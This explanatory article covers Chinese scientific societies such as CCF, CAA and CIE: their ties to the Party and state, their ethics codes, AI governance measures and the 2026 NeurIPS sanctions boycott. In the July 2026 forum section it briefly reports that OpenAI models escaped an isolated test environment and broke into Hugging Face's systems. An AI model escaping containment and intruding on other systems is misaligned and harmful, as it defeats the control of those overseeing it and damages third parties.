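# The China Computer Federation and Other Chinese Scientific Societies in AI Ethics, Safety and Governance

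## The societies and their AI committees and conferences

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the official umbrella body of China's national scientific societies. Its members include the China Computer Federation (CCF), the Chinese Association of Automation (CAA) and the Chinese Institute of Electronics (CIE). All three work on artificial intelligence, and another member, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, is devoted to it. Chinese scientific societies hold conferences, publish journals and award prizes, and some have taken up the ethics and governance of AI. In 2026 they were involved in a March boycott of NeurIPS, a leading international AI conference, and an April statement on global AI governance issued by 16 scientific bodies.

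### CAST and its member societies

CAST's charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), defines it as a "people's organisation" led by the Communist Party, a category that also includes the official trade unions and the women's federation. Its stated role is to link the Party and government with the country's scientists and engineers. Xi Jinping addressed the July 2026 meeting that included CAST's 11th national congress, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). That month Wang Guangqian, a hydraulics scientist, replaced Wan Gang, who had been chairman for a decade, according to Caixin's *Hydraulics Scientist Tapped to Lead China's Top Science Association* (2026). He Junke heads both CAST's leading Party group and its secretariat, and held both posts when he presided over the forum reported in CPPCC's *Wang Guangqian attends main forum of 28th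 CAST annual meeting in Beijing* (2026), a news item from the state's main political advisory body.

A national society in China registers with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and a second official body supervises its professional work. CAST can be that supervisor. A society can also join CAST as a member, even if it has a different supervisor, and many societies are both supervised by CAST and members of it. The terms for both are in CAST's general rules for national societies, the *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019). To join, a society needs at least 1,000 individual members, a permanent office with full-time staff, a journal, a working Party organisation and, normally, an income of at least 1 million yuan a year. Members may send delegates to CAST's congress and receive CAST money for their activities. They must accept CAST's leadership, carry out its decisions and take on the tasks it gives them.

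That last duty makes any joint statement that CAST organises harder to interpret. A society may sign to express its members' opinion, to do a job for CAST, or both, and an outsider cannot tell which from the signature alone. If a society neglects its duties, CAST can summon its leaders for a talk, set a deadline for improvement, issue a warning and finally end its membership. If a society under its supervision seriously breaks the law or Party and state discipline, CAST can ask the registration authority to strike it off.

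CCF's current statutes, *中国计算机学会章程* (2024), which its members' congress passed in October 2023, illustrate what a society can do on its own account. They allow CCF to hold conferences, publish journals, train people and assess their professional skills, give awards, help draft technical standards, evaluate research results and advise the government. Awards need official approval, and government departments commission some of the evaluation work. CCF cannot make law, and the heaviest penalty it can impose is expelling a member.

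CCF's influence comes mostly through its reputation. It publishes a ranked catalogue of computing conferences and journals, the CCF recommended list, and researchers care which venues count. Societies also publish "group standards", which are technical standards that companies adopt by choice. In 2022 the Chinese Institute of Electronics counted more than 240 of these, finished or in preparation. According to CCF (2025), its science and technology consulting committee completed 14 advisory reports for government in the summer of 2025.

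Technical committees do much of the specialist work. Each is a standing group that runs meetings and publications in one research field. The committees have no separate legal existence. A CCF committee may not write its own statutes, and CCF is legally liable for its activities. Under CCF's event rules (CCF, 2020), CCF itself, rather than a committee, must be the official host of a conference and take on the "political, legal and economic" responsibility. A meeting of CCF's AI committee is therefore a CCF meeting, and CCF has a reason to care what happens there, but it doesn't necessarily share a speaker's opinion, let alone adopt it.

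### The China Computer Federation

CCF began in June 1962 as the computer committee of CIE. It stopped work during the Cultural Revolution, resumed in 1979 as CIE's computer society, and took its present name in 1985. In its current profile, CCF reports 100,000 paid members, 40 technical committees, 16 working committees and 37 local chapters. Membership has grown fast from the 55,000 reported in CCF (2019).

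CCF (2024) reported that Sun Ninghui became CCF president in January 2024, with Hu Shimin, Jin Hai and Chen Jian as vice-presidents. The statutes limit a president to one four-year term, so a successor is due around the end of 2027.

CCF's *Technical Committees* lists four committees that deal directly with AI, covering artificial intelligence and pattern recognition, computer vision, speech and dialogue, and intelligent robots. Several others work on related problems that matter for the safety of AI systems, including formal methods (mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended), fault-tolerant computing, computer security and information security. No committee on the list is named for AI safety or AI governance. A separate CCF committee handles ethics.

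CCF's main conference is the China National Computer Congress, a yearly meeting that covers all of computing. CCF puts attendance at more than 7,000, but it gave the same figure in 2019, when it had little more than half its current membership, so the number is probably out of date. CCF also runs the national programming olympiad for teenagers.

CCF's closest partners abroad are two US-based societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society. In October 2026, seven months after the NeurIPS boycott, CCF met both in Chengdu and renewed its cooperation agreement with the IEEE Computer Society. CCF (2026) described the ACM meeting as a search for new cooperation "amid a complex international landscape". That week CCF also held talks with the computing societies of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong. CCF's formal ties with the two US-based societies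 were still in place that autumn, whatever effect the boycott had on its relations with NeurIPS.

### The Chinese Association of Automation

The Chinese Association of Automation (CAA) was founded in 1961. It defines automation broadly, from control theory and factory systems to robots, self-driving vehicles and machine intelligence, so a society for control engineers is also active in AI. Its president, Yang Mengfei of the China Academy of Space Technology, took over in May 2025 from Zheng Nanning, a computer-vision researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University who had led CAA for more than ten years. Wang Fei-Yue, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, chairs the board of supervisors. In his New Year message in CAA's monthly newsletter, *中国自动化学会通讯* (2026), Wang counted 68 technical committees, 12 working committees and 30 provincial automation societies in CAA's network.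 CAA has many more technical committees than CCF. One CAA committee covers the autonomous control of unmanned aircraft.

CAA's largest regular event is the Chinese Automation Congress, a general conference for the field. CAA also runs more specialised meetings, including a national conference on industrial software and the Chinese round of the RoboCup robot competition. It and the Institute of Automation announced a forum on machine decision-making for June 2025 in Nanjing, with a programme covering large models, reinforcement learning and robots that learn by acting in the physical world. Zheng's report to the 2025 congress, in the Chinese Association of Automation's *中国自动化学会通讯* (2025), gave a total of more than a thousand academic events a year with an audience of nearly 50 million. The audience figure seems too large for in-person attendance and presumably counts online views.

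CAA also has an international role in AI policy through CAST. CAST runs a set of committees for taking part in United Nations consultations and held a work conference for them in 2026. In 2025 CAA set up the committee on AI capacity building, which in UN usage means helping countries, mostly poorer ones, to develop and use AI. Its January 2026 newsletter carried a report on a training course for China and South-East Asian countries, held together with a seminar on frontier AI and its governance.

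Individual members also use the newsletter to argue about policy. In the May 2025 issue, Wang Fei-Yue wrote about the Chinese language model DeepSeek and urged more attention to AI governance. He held high office in CAA, but the editors print a standing notice that articles reflect only their authors' views.

### The Chinese Institute of Electronics

CIE was founded in 1962, and CCF grew out of it. In its 2022 brochure, CIE reported more than 100,000 individual members and over 600 member organisations, which makes it similar in size to CCF. It had 47 specialist branches and 17 expert committees, one of them on intelligent human-machine interaction. Its president at the time was Zhang Feng, a former chief engineer of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The vice-presidents included a serving vice-minister of that ministry and senior executives of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

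The two societies have continued to share people. Mei Hong, CCF's president before Sun, had earlier been a vice-president of CIE, according to Mei's *Personal Homepage*.

CIE's AI work leans towards industry. Its best-known event is probably the World Robot Conference, which includes a trade exhibition and a contest. It also organises an international conference on intelligent unmanned systems and has written group standards for robots. Its policy publications include reports on AI development worldwide and white papers on what Chinese planners call "new-generation" AI. CIE hosts a CAST research institute on the "intelligent society" and runs CAST's committee for UN consultations on information and communication technology, the counterpart of CAA's committee on AI.

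### Smaller societies

Other CAST members, including the societies for image and graphics, cryptology, and command and control, deal with AI within their own fields. The Chinese Information Processing Society of China, founded in 1981, works on processing the Chinese language by computer. It has a committee on large models and text generation and holds the China National Conference on Computational Linguistics every year.

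In February 2026 Liu Ruochuan of Peking University applied to set up a committee on mathematics and AI within the Chinese Mathematical Society. The application, the Chinese Mathematical Society's *拟申请设立中国数学会分支机构申请表* (2026), argues in part that current AI models have fundamental weaknesses in the reliability of their reasoning, in explainability and in *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". It argues that mathematics could help because formal languages and proof allow people to verify what a system does.

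### How close each society stands to the state

All of these societies work under Party leadership. In those that CAST supervises, the Party body in the society's council answers to a Party committee at CAST. CAST's secretariat must approve a members' congress before it meets, and a society must obtain CAST's consent to change its president or vice-presidents before holding the vote that its statutes prescribe. At CAA's 2025 congress, Luo Hui, a member of CAST's leading Party group, told the delegates that Party-building was an important political task and asked CAA to strengthen its Party committee's political gatekeeping.

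The societies differ in who runs and funds their offices. CIE is the closest to government. CAST guides its professional work, but the staff who prepare CIE's reports and conferences work for a secretariat that is a public institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry also makes AI policy, and with seven other departments it issued the plan for AI in manufacturing that CAA reprinted in January 2026. Readers therefore have good reason to compare a CIE paper on AI with the ministry's position before treating it as an independent view from engineers.

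CAA depends instead on a research institute, the Institute of Automation. CAA's office shares the institute's address at 95 Zhongguancun East Road in Beijing and uses the institute's e-mail domain. Yuan Dong, the institute's Party secretary, told the 2025 congress that the institute was CAA's "supporting unit". CAST's rules require a supporting unit to provide a society's office with the staff, materials and money it needs. The institute is also a state body, but it does research and does not regulate anyone.

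Of the societies, CCF has the strongest claim to being self-governing. It describes itself as independent, with "no funding from government", and says its members choose its boards in open elections with more candidates than seats. Its statutes allow it to accept government grants, so going without them is a practice rather than a requirement.

Some evidence for the elections comes from outside CCF. Northwestern Polytechnical University, three of whose professors won council seats in 2019, reported that members' delegates chose the council by secret ballot in a competitive election. CAST's general rules ban voting by applause but don't require more candidates than seats, so CCF went further than it had to. However, members don't elect every delegate. Under CCF's 2023 rules for choosing delegates, *中国计算机学会会员代表大会会员代表产生办法*, members of the outgoing executive board can take seats without election,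 and that board can invite additional delegates.

CCF's council has procedural rights against its president. Under the society's 2019 board rules, *中国计算机学会理事会条例*, a fifth of the council can force a meeting within four weeks, votes on appointments and removals must be secret, and a president who spends six consecutive months abroad loses the post. These rules protect members from their officers, but they don't protect CCF from CAST, which has to review even an amendment to the statutes before the Ministry of Civil Affairs can approve it.

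## Ethics committees, codes of conduct and ethics meetings

CCF has had a written code of research conduct since 2006. In June 2020 it announced a Committee on Professional and Academic Ethics to write a broader code for the computing profession. The committee had members by 2022, but CCF does not appear to have published a professional code since.

### The committee of 2020

CCF (2020) explained the new committee by saying that a society of computing professionals should set norms of conduct and require its members, and others in the field, to follow them. CCF also wanted a code to make its values visible, and wrote that these should agree with the "universal value orientation of human beings". It did not say that a scandal or product failure had prompted the committee, and its statement of purpose did not mention AI.

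The committee's remit covered both practitioners and organisations, by which CCF meant research institutions and companies that supply products. Including organisations was sensible, because a programmer rarely decides alone when a product ships, and a code for individuals leaves out the people who set the deadline. It is also hard to carry out, because CCF can expel a corporate member but has little influence over a company that never joined. The committee could only propose rules, which CCF's board had to approve before publication.

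CCF wanted one chair from technology and one from philosophy. It chose Chen Daoxu, a computer scientist at Nanjing University who had run CCF's education committee, and Wang Guoyu, a philosopher at Fudan University. Wang directed a research centre on the ethics and governance of science and technology, had led a national project on ethics policy for precision medicine, and advised Shanghai's experimental zone for AI.

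In autumn 2022 Li Chao, who researches computer architecture at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described himself as a standing member of the committee in the slides for his course *Computer Ethics* (2022). The committee's status since then is unclear. CCF's undated page *17 Working Committees and their functions* does not mention it, but the page describes only 16 committees, so the omission may be an oversight. There, CCF assigns complaints about members' academic ethics to its Committee on Academic Affairs, which also reviews the rankings in the CCF recommended list. A Committee on Technology for Good runs public-welfare projects and picks exemplary cases each year. CCF gives neither committee a task concerning the safety of AI products.

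### The 2006 code

CCF seems to have published only one code of conduct, its academic ethics norms, the *中国计算机学会学术道德规范* (2006). CCF's executive board passed them on 3 June 2006 for a two-year trial. They were to take full effect once the members' congress also passed them, but it is unclear whether the congress ever did.

The norms bind more people than CCF's members. They also cover CCF's own bodies, organisations under contract with it, and anyone who takes part in its academic activities or publishes there. A foreign researcher who submits a paper to a CCF conference therefore comes under them. The duties are those of an honest academic:

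| Article | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Respect others' intellectual property, cite sources, do not plagiarise | Loss of membership and a two-year bar on joining; CCF venues refuse the offender's papers for four years |
| 4 | Do not fabricate or falsify results, data or citations | The same |
| 5 | Assess one's own and others' work objectively; report one's academic record truthfully | A warning, up to loss of CCF awards and honours |
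| 6 | Review and judge awards fairly; accept no gifts of money | The same |
| 7 | Present accepted papers in person or through a representative; do not submit a paper twice | CCF venues refuse the offender's papers for four years, if there was no good reason |

For any breach, CCF also publishes the offender's name and conduct on its website and in its periodicals. None of the 2006 articles mentions AI or deals with software products or public safety.

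Suppose a CCF member tests the pedestrian-detection system of a self-driving car and finds that it often fails in heavy rain. Her manager tells her to release it anyway. The norms apply to people "engaged in academic activities", and releasing a product is not an academic activity, so she can release the system without breaking any of their articles.

Now suppose that she writes up the system for a CCF conference and alters the rain results to make it look reliable. Article 4 forbids authors to "fabricate or tamper with research results, experimental data or cited material" to reach the conclusion they want. CCF could expel her, publish her name and refuse her papers for four years. If she merely left out the rain tests, Article 4 might still apply, but she could dispute that more easily. Article 5 could also apply if she sat on a panel appraising the system, because it calls for "comprehensive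 and objective" analysis based on adequate data. The penalty for a misleading appraisal would be lighter, and may be only a warning even if the system is dangerous, whereas submitting one paper to two conferences can bring a four-year ban from CCF publications.

So CCF can punish the engineer for lying in a paper about the fault, but not for exposing the public to it. The norms also give her no professional duty to cite if she refuses the order, and no protection if she reports the fault outside the company.

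Other societies' codes do cover this case. In a lecture on professional responsibility from the same course, Li quoted the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, which requires people who design and develop systems to watch for potential dangers and alert others to them. Under that rule, the engineer would at least have to warn people about the rain. Li told his students to put the public interest first and listed whistleblowing as part of professional spirit. He also rejected the excuse that a large project is everybody's responsibility, which in practice frees each person from responsibility.

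Li's main example was the computerised dispatch system that London's ambulance service switched on in October 1992. It sent two vehicles to some calls and distant vehicles to others, lost call records and finally crashed. Li listed several causes, including a contract award that considered price but neglected quality, an inexperienced software firm, incomplete staff training and the lack of a full test before the system went live. Li presented this in a university course, so it is not CCF policy, but it suggests that the committee had ample material for a professional code.

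Ethics codes are often criticised as unenforceable. A Chinese state committee issued national AI ethics norms in September 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in introducing its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the document specified no means of enforcement and no punishments. The scientific societies are not known to have replied to this kind of criticism.

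CCF's 2006 norms are less open to this criticism, since they do set penalties, but the penalties mainly hurt academics. A professor whose students need conference papers has a lot to lose from a four-year ban, and publication of the offence might end a career. These penalties might matter little to a product manager who has never published anything, yet the product manager is more likely to decide whether to release a product such as a car.

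### The automation and electronics societies

CAA has also concentrated on research conduct. In 2025 it revised its academic ethics norms, which are still labelled a trial version, and set up a committee on academic conduct. CAA's president, Yang Mengfei, and the chair of its supervisors, Wang Fei-Yue, both reported this in their New Year messages in the society's January 2026 newsletter, but neither connected the changes with AI ethics. Yang described regular self-inspections. Wang linked the changes to strict peer review, clean procedures for awards and joint projects, and the Party's rules against official extravagance.

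Such norms can still matter for AI indirectly. In the same newsletter, CAA advertised that it evaluates research results for universities, institutes and companies as an independent third party. If a company wants a national society to confirm that its control system works, the evaluator's honesty affects safety, even if the norms are not written as safety rules.

In its December 2023 newsletter, CAA reprinted the government's trial measures for science and technology ethics review for its members. This informed control engineers of the measures but did not make the measures a CAA code.

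The same issue covered the 2023 Chinese Automation Congress in Chongqing, which had more than 3,000 participants and 38 specialist forums. CAA highlighted forum topics such as connected vehicles, robots, energy, education and brain-machine intelligence, but not ethics. Safety came up in at least one plenary talk, in which Gao Xinbo, president of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, described how to turn an artist's sketch, based partly on blurred surveillance footage, into a clear photograph for face recognition. If the model invents a detail, the system could identify the wrong person. Gao raised the general problem at the end, calling for models that are reliable and explainable and do not hallucinate, but he presented it as a research problem and proposed no rule on when to use such pictures.

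Yang Shanlin of Hefei University of Technology told the congress that generative AI had huge potential in modern war, where it could produce plans that commanders would order and troops would carry out. The published text of his talk does not discuss limits on that use. Both men were speaking for themselves.

CAA's engineering work is more relevant to the problem of the faulty car. Its January 2026 newsletter included a survey of methods for generating safety-critical scenarios for self-driving vehicles. These are rare, dangerous situations that ordinary test drives seldom encounter, which could include a pedestrian stepping out in a downpour. CAA also invited proposals for new group standards in the same issue.

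A group standard can prescribe a particular test, whereas applying a code of conduct depends on someone's judgement. CIE has long experience with such standards, and CCF set out its own procedure in its *中国计算机学会标准管理办法* (2022). CCF gives priority to fields that have no national or industry standard yet, and it encourages standards stricter than the national ones. Senior individual members and larger corporate members can apply to join the committee in charge. This brings in people who know how companies build and sell systems, but it also lets companies help set requirements for their own products. CCF could use the procedure to specify how a developer must test a driving system in rain before release, though the developer could ignore the standard unless a customer or regulator insisted on it.

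### The state's measures on AI ethics review

China's government has been building a compulsory system of ethics review for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and ten other bodies, including CAST, published draft trial measures in August 2025. A final trial version followed in April 2026, according to CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The joint initiative on AI governance, which called for routine ethics review, came out the same month.

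The draft makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for reviewing their own work. Those with the means must set up an ethics committee, and others can use an outside service centre. Scientific societies come under "S&T-related social organizations", which CSET describes in a note as at least quasi-official.

Five articles of the draft give these societies a role. Article 4 encourages them to help write, validate and promote standards for AI ethics, including group standards. Article 6 encourages research, for instance on technical ways to prevent ethical risks, and Articles 7 and 8 cover public education and professional training. Article 34 is potentially the most important, since it allows societies to "formulate specific rules and guidelines for S&T ethics reviews in their respective fields".

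The draft's articles only encourage or permit these activities, and none authorises a society to inspect a company, approve a project or punish anyone. Under Article 32, violations are punished under the national law on scientific and technological progress and other existing laws. The April version may have changed these terms.

Even so, Article 34 would give a society a way to influence decisions that its own code cannot affect. Under the draft, an ethics committee has to consider whether a system can withstand extreme conditions and whether its users can intervene. Those questions are vague, and the committee may include only a few engineers. If CCF or CAA wrote a guideline on what counts as adequate evidence for a driving system, the committee could ask for that evidence, and the engineer with the rain problem could show the guideline to her manager. The guideline would be enforced through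 the review, so it would matter less that the society had few sanctions of its own. CCF does not appear to have published such a guideline for AI so far, but the final measures were only a few months old in late 2026.

### The July 2026 forum

CAST's annual meeting in Beijing included a forum on "AI ethics and governance" on 25 July 2026. The China News Service report *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) does not identify the society that organised the forum or mention any code or joint statement, so the arguments below are the speakers' own.

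The reporters cited a recent incident at OpenAI as background to the forum. OpenAI had acknowledged that, during an internal evaluation, its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Zeng Yi of Renmin University argued that a language model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in its training text, and that the model has not formed human values of its own. His team had catalogued 176 types of harmful human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models. Zeng concluded that many risks had yet to surface. He may be right, but current models may also lack some of those behaviours. Finding out would take tests designed to provoke the missing types.

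Chen Xiaoping, who heads the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, was more concerned with deployment. He warned that when opaque generative models can also act as agents, industrial accidents become a routine risk and responsibility becomes harder to establish. He also worried about failures of AI-run infrastructure, growing social division, and public understanding that lags far behind the technology.

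Several participants thought absolute safety was unattainable and preferred to reduce risk and build defences that people can control. The two speakers, Zeng and Chen, differed on where to begin. Zeng wanted developers to build self-perception, perspective-taking and empathy into a model so that it could make its own moral judgements, with outside governance as a second support. Chen wanted each kind of AI to meet technical and operating requirements suited to its use, with a person checking the output where necessary. Chen's proposal is much easier for a scientific society to act on, because societies already write technical standards and nobody yet knows how to write one for empathy.

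## The boycott of the NeurIPS conference in March 2026

A foundation based in California runs NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, so the foundation must follow US law even when the conference takes place abroad. In March 2026 the foundation published a rule on US sanctions that seemed to shut out Huawei and other Chinese companies. CCF, CAA and the China Society of Image and Graphics called for a boycott, and CAST withdrew its support for Chinese researchers who took part. NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule four days after publishing it.

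### From the handbook to the apology

The rule appeared on 23 March in the handbook for authors. An unsigned blog analysis, *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), reproduces the original wording. The foundation wrote that US law forbade it to provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing "sanctioned institutions", and that it therefore could not accept papers from those institutions. The text linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces economic sanctions.

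That tool covers several lists with different legal effects. The strictest is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The US freezes the assets of people and organisations on it, and US persons generally may not deal with them. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on another list, of companies that the US government links to China's military, which only bars Americans from trading their listed securities. Reviewing a Huawei paper does not involve trading securities, but the handbook did not specify which list applied. The press often confused the two lists. A machine-written summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly places both companies on the SDN list.

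In a response on 25 March, CCF accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and demanded that all institutions regain equal rights to submit papers, according to Zhan Yuan's *Guangming Daily* report, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026). It asked all Chinese computer scientists, not only its members, to refuse to review or do other academic work for NeurIPS and not to submit papers to it. CCF said it would remove NeurIPS from the CCF recommended list if NeurIPS did not promptly correct its mistake.

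CAA made a similar appeal to its members, according to *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), an AFP story in The Star. *NeurIPS reverses policy excluding US sanctioned entities after boycott calls* reports that the China Society of Image and Graphics also joined.

Individual researchers had already declined to serve the conference. Caixin's summary names Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of Tencent, who declined senior roles, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who declined to review for the first time since 2020. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that on 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, also refused to review.

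CAST announced its own measures on 27 March. It stopped taking applications for funding for travel to NeurIPS 2026 and stopped accepting the conference's papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its projects. NeurIPS apologised on X the same day, according to The Transmitter, after a vaguer reply the day before. CAST's announcement probably came before the apology, since Zhan's report on it was online by early afternoon in Beijing, when it was still the evening of 26 March in California.

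In the apology, which also went up on the conference's website, NeurIPS's *2026 Conference*, the organisers explained that they had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than they had to follow. They blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. The new text, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only those on the SDN list and anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with them. NeurIPS now considers papers from "Non-SDN" institutions, which lets Huawei and SMIC back in. (The new text also places OFAC in the State Department, which does not inspire much confidence in the second round of legal checking.)

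So NeurIPS kept a sanctions rule, but it is uncertain how many Chinese institutions the rule still excludes. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) put the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, but it was describing the original rule, so the figure may cover a wider set of restrictions.

### What CCF could withhold

CCF's catalogue sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. The AI section of the current edition lists seven conferences in class A, including NeurIPS, 14 in class B and 22 in class C. CCF has no power over university appointments, but the list matters because universities have chosen to use it. A school of computing that has to compare a paper on computer vision with one on planning may have nobody who can judge both, and a letter grade from a national society gives it an easy way to decide.

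According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone (*IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, 2026), CCF's classes are directly tied to promotion and performance reviews at Chinese universities. They also guide planning at China University of Petroleum (2025), which gives its computing researchers a calendar of conference deadlines that starts with class A. If CCF removed NeurIPS from its list, a paper there could count for much less when a lecturer seeks promotion.

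Some evidence suggests that researchers care less about CCF's letter grades than this implies. CCF recently moved another large conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), from class A to class B. IJCAI still received more than 4,000 Chinese submissions in 2026, over 60% of its total, and accepted 541 of them. Leiphone concluded that people may overestimate the influence of CCF's rankings. That may be right, but its article gives no Chinese total from earlier years for comparison, and papers at class B conferences still earn researchers some credit. Removal from the list would be a much harsher penalty than losing one grade.

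CCF's call to stop reviewing threatened NeurIPS more immediately than its call to stop submitting papers. The 2025 conference received more than 21,500 submissions and relied on over 20,000 reviewers and more than 1,600 area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviews. NeurIPS could have made up for lost papers by accepting a larger share of the rest, but losing reviewers would have meant overloading the others or accepting worse reviews. Fewer Chinese papers would also have needed fewer reviews, so the conference would have been worst off if Chinese reviewers had followed CCF's call and Chinese authors had kept submitting.

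CCF appears not to have carried out its threat to remove NeurIPS from its rankings, although some websites reported that it had. *CCF评级AI方向整理*, a copy of the rankings online in June 2026, lists NeurIPS in class A. It already shows IJCAI in class B, so it is not simply an old edition. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University page with the 2026 deadlines also lists NeurIPS under rank A.

Whether NeurIPS met CCF's condition depends on how one interprets that demand. CCF had called for equal rights for "all institutions", and NeurIPS still turns away those on the SDN list. But NeurIPS states that its narrowed policy matches those of the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE, and CCF renewed its agreement with the IEEE Computer Society that October. CCF therefore appears willing to tolerate a conference that follows the SDN list.

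### CAST's money and its exception

CAST's *Statement* (2026) is narrower than some news reports implied. As its first measure, CAST redirected the money for attending NeurIPS to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars".

Under the second measure, CAST no longer counts NeurIPS 2026 papers among the best works that applicants submit when seeking project funding. The measure does not affect papers from earlier years or applications to other funders. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that CAST's recognition directly affects tenure, grants and institutional rankings across the country. The statement does not set out such broad effects, though a cautious university might follow CAST's lead without being told to.

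If NeurIPS accepts a lecturer's paper for 2026, CAST won't pay for her flight to Sydney, and she can't use the paper as a representative work in a CAST application. She can still travel on another grant, and her university can still count the paper as class A when it considers her for promotion.

As an exception, CAST continues to recognise the "academic influence" of NeurIPS 2026 papers by Chinese scholars if the relevant national societies evaluate them fairly and by academic norms. This lets CAST punish the conference without declaring the research worthless. It also moves the judgement of the papers from a foreign programme committee to Chinese societies. For most NeurIPS papers, the obvious evaluator would be CCF, which had asked people not to submit.

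The exception's benefit to the lecturer is less clear. Recognising a paper's influence is not quite the same as accepting the paper in an application, and the statement does not specify how a society should evaluate the paper or whether a good result would restore its status. No society is known to have set up a procedure for this.

### What US law required

NeurIPS said it had no choice, because a foundation registered in California has to obey US sanctions and would break the law if it knowingly provided a forbidden service to a listed organisation. That is a good argument for having some rule, but it didn't justify the first version. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* pointed out that other US restrictions limit business with the organisations they cover, but don't apply to academic publishing or conference attendance.

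No court has decided the harder legal question of whether peer review is a prohibited service even for someone on the SDN list. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, which allowed the IEEE's journals to continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. According to Caixin, OFAC accepted ordinary peer review and copyediting but warned that rewriting a paper or co-authoring it with a sanctioned party could violate sanctions. NeurIPS's flat statement that peer review is a prohibited service looks stricter than OFAC's 2004 position. However, that decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, and different rules may apply to an organisation that OFAC has listed by name.

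*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describes two other sources of law that also leave the question unsettled. US sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but the exemption protects finished works and may not cover help in producing them. In a 2024 court settlement, OFAC agreed that sanctioned people could speak at certain public conferences, on conditions that included no payments and no technical assistance. Peer review can involve more than hearing a speech, because reviewers may ask for new experiments and then comment on a revised draft. A cautious lawyer could therefore defend the narrowed rule, though one willing to take more legal risk could probably defend reviewing everyone's submissions.

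NeurIPS could also have asked the US government for exemptions for sanctioned institutions. Yasser Roudi, who studies disordered systems at King's College London and was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that the organisers should at least disclose whether they had done so. He and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, were open to holding such conferences outside the US. That would help people who cannot get American visas, but the sanctions rule would still apply, as it did to the 2026 meeting planned for Sydney, unless the foundation itself also moved out of the US.

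A similar dispute in 2019 ended with more legal certainty. The IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its export-control list. CCF reacted much as it did in 2026, and the IEEE lifted the ban after strong opposition from Chinese academics. The Commerce Department confirmed that its export controls did not cover peer review, but OFAC issued no such clarification in 2026. The foundation's current rule depends on its own interpretation of its duties, so new lawyers or stricter enforcement could lead it to widen the rule again.

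### The charge of politics

CAST's language was much harsher than CCF's. In a commentary published around the time of its measures, it accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange" and warned that scholars would reject any conference tainted by "political sycophancy". It also linked the affair to China's goal of self-reliance in science and technology, a national policy rather than a principle of open science.

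The basic complaint was fair, because the March rule sorted papers by the author's employer, and an employer's place on a US list does not affect whether a proof is correct. Many researchers outside China objected for the same reason. Zador told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Tan welcomed the correction but still disliked academic publishing being "subject to unilateral U.S. control".

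But CAST's response has the same defect. It discounts a paper because of where it appeared, regardless of whether the work is correct, and it harms Chinese researchers who had no part in writing the handbook. CCF's position is easier to defend because CCF asked for voluntary refusals and tied its one formal penalty to a condition that NeurIPS could meet, whereas CAST's statement includes no condition for lifting its measures. CAST is also poorly placed to complain that others have brought politics into science, since it is under Party leadership and is withdrawing money over a political grievance.

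The Chinese societies also had a grievance about who runs NeurIPS. The foundation's public list of board members for 2025 included nobody from a mainland Chinese institution, although such institutions supply a large part of the programme. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts their share of accepted papers at roughly 12% to 15%. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites an analysis by AI World, a tool that maps the field, in which China overtook the US in papers at the 2025 conference and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they credit papers with authors in several countries differently, but on either count a full Chinese boycott would have hurt the conference.

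The Chinese threats of a boycott probably made NeurIPS correct its first rule sooner. The timing fits, and NeurIPS mentioned the alarm in the community in its apology. But the rule was also a legal mistake that NeurIPS had good reason to correct, and researchers in other countries were pressing for the same change. NeurIPS did not meet the larger demand that it accept papers from everyone.

### From April to the conference in Sydney

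CAST did not relent after the apology. In mid-April, the week after it organised a joint initiative against "academic barriers", The Wire China reported that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers. CAST does not appear to have withdrawn either measure by early December. CCF, CAA and the China Society of Image and Graphics are also not known to have formally ended their calls for a boycott, though the main reason for CCF's threat had largely gone.

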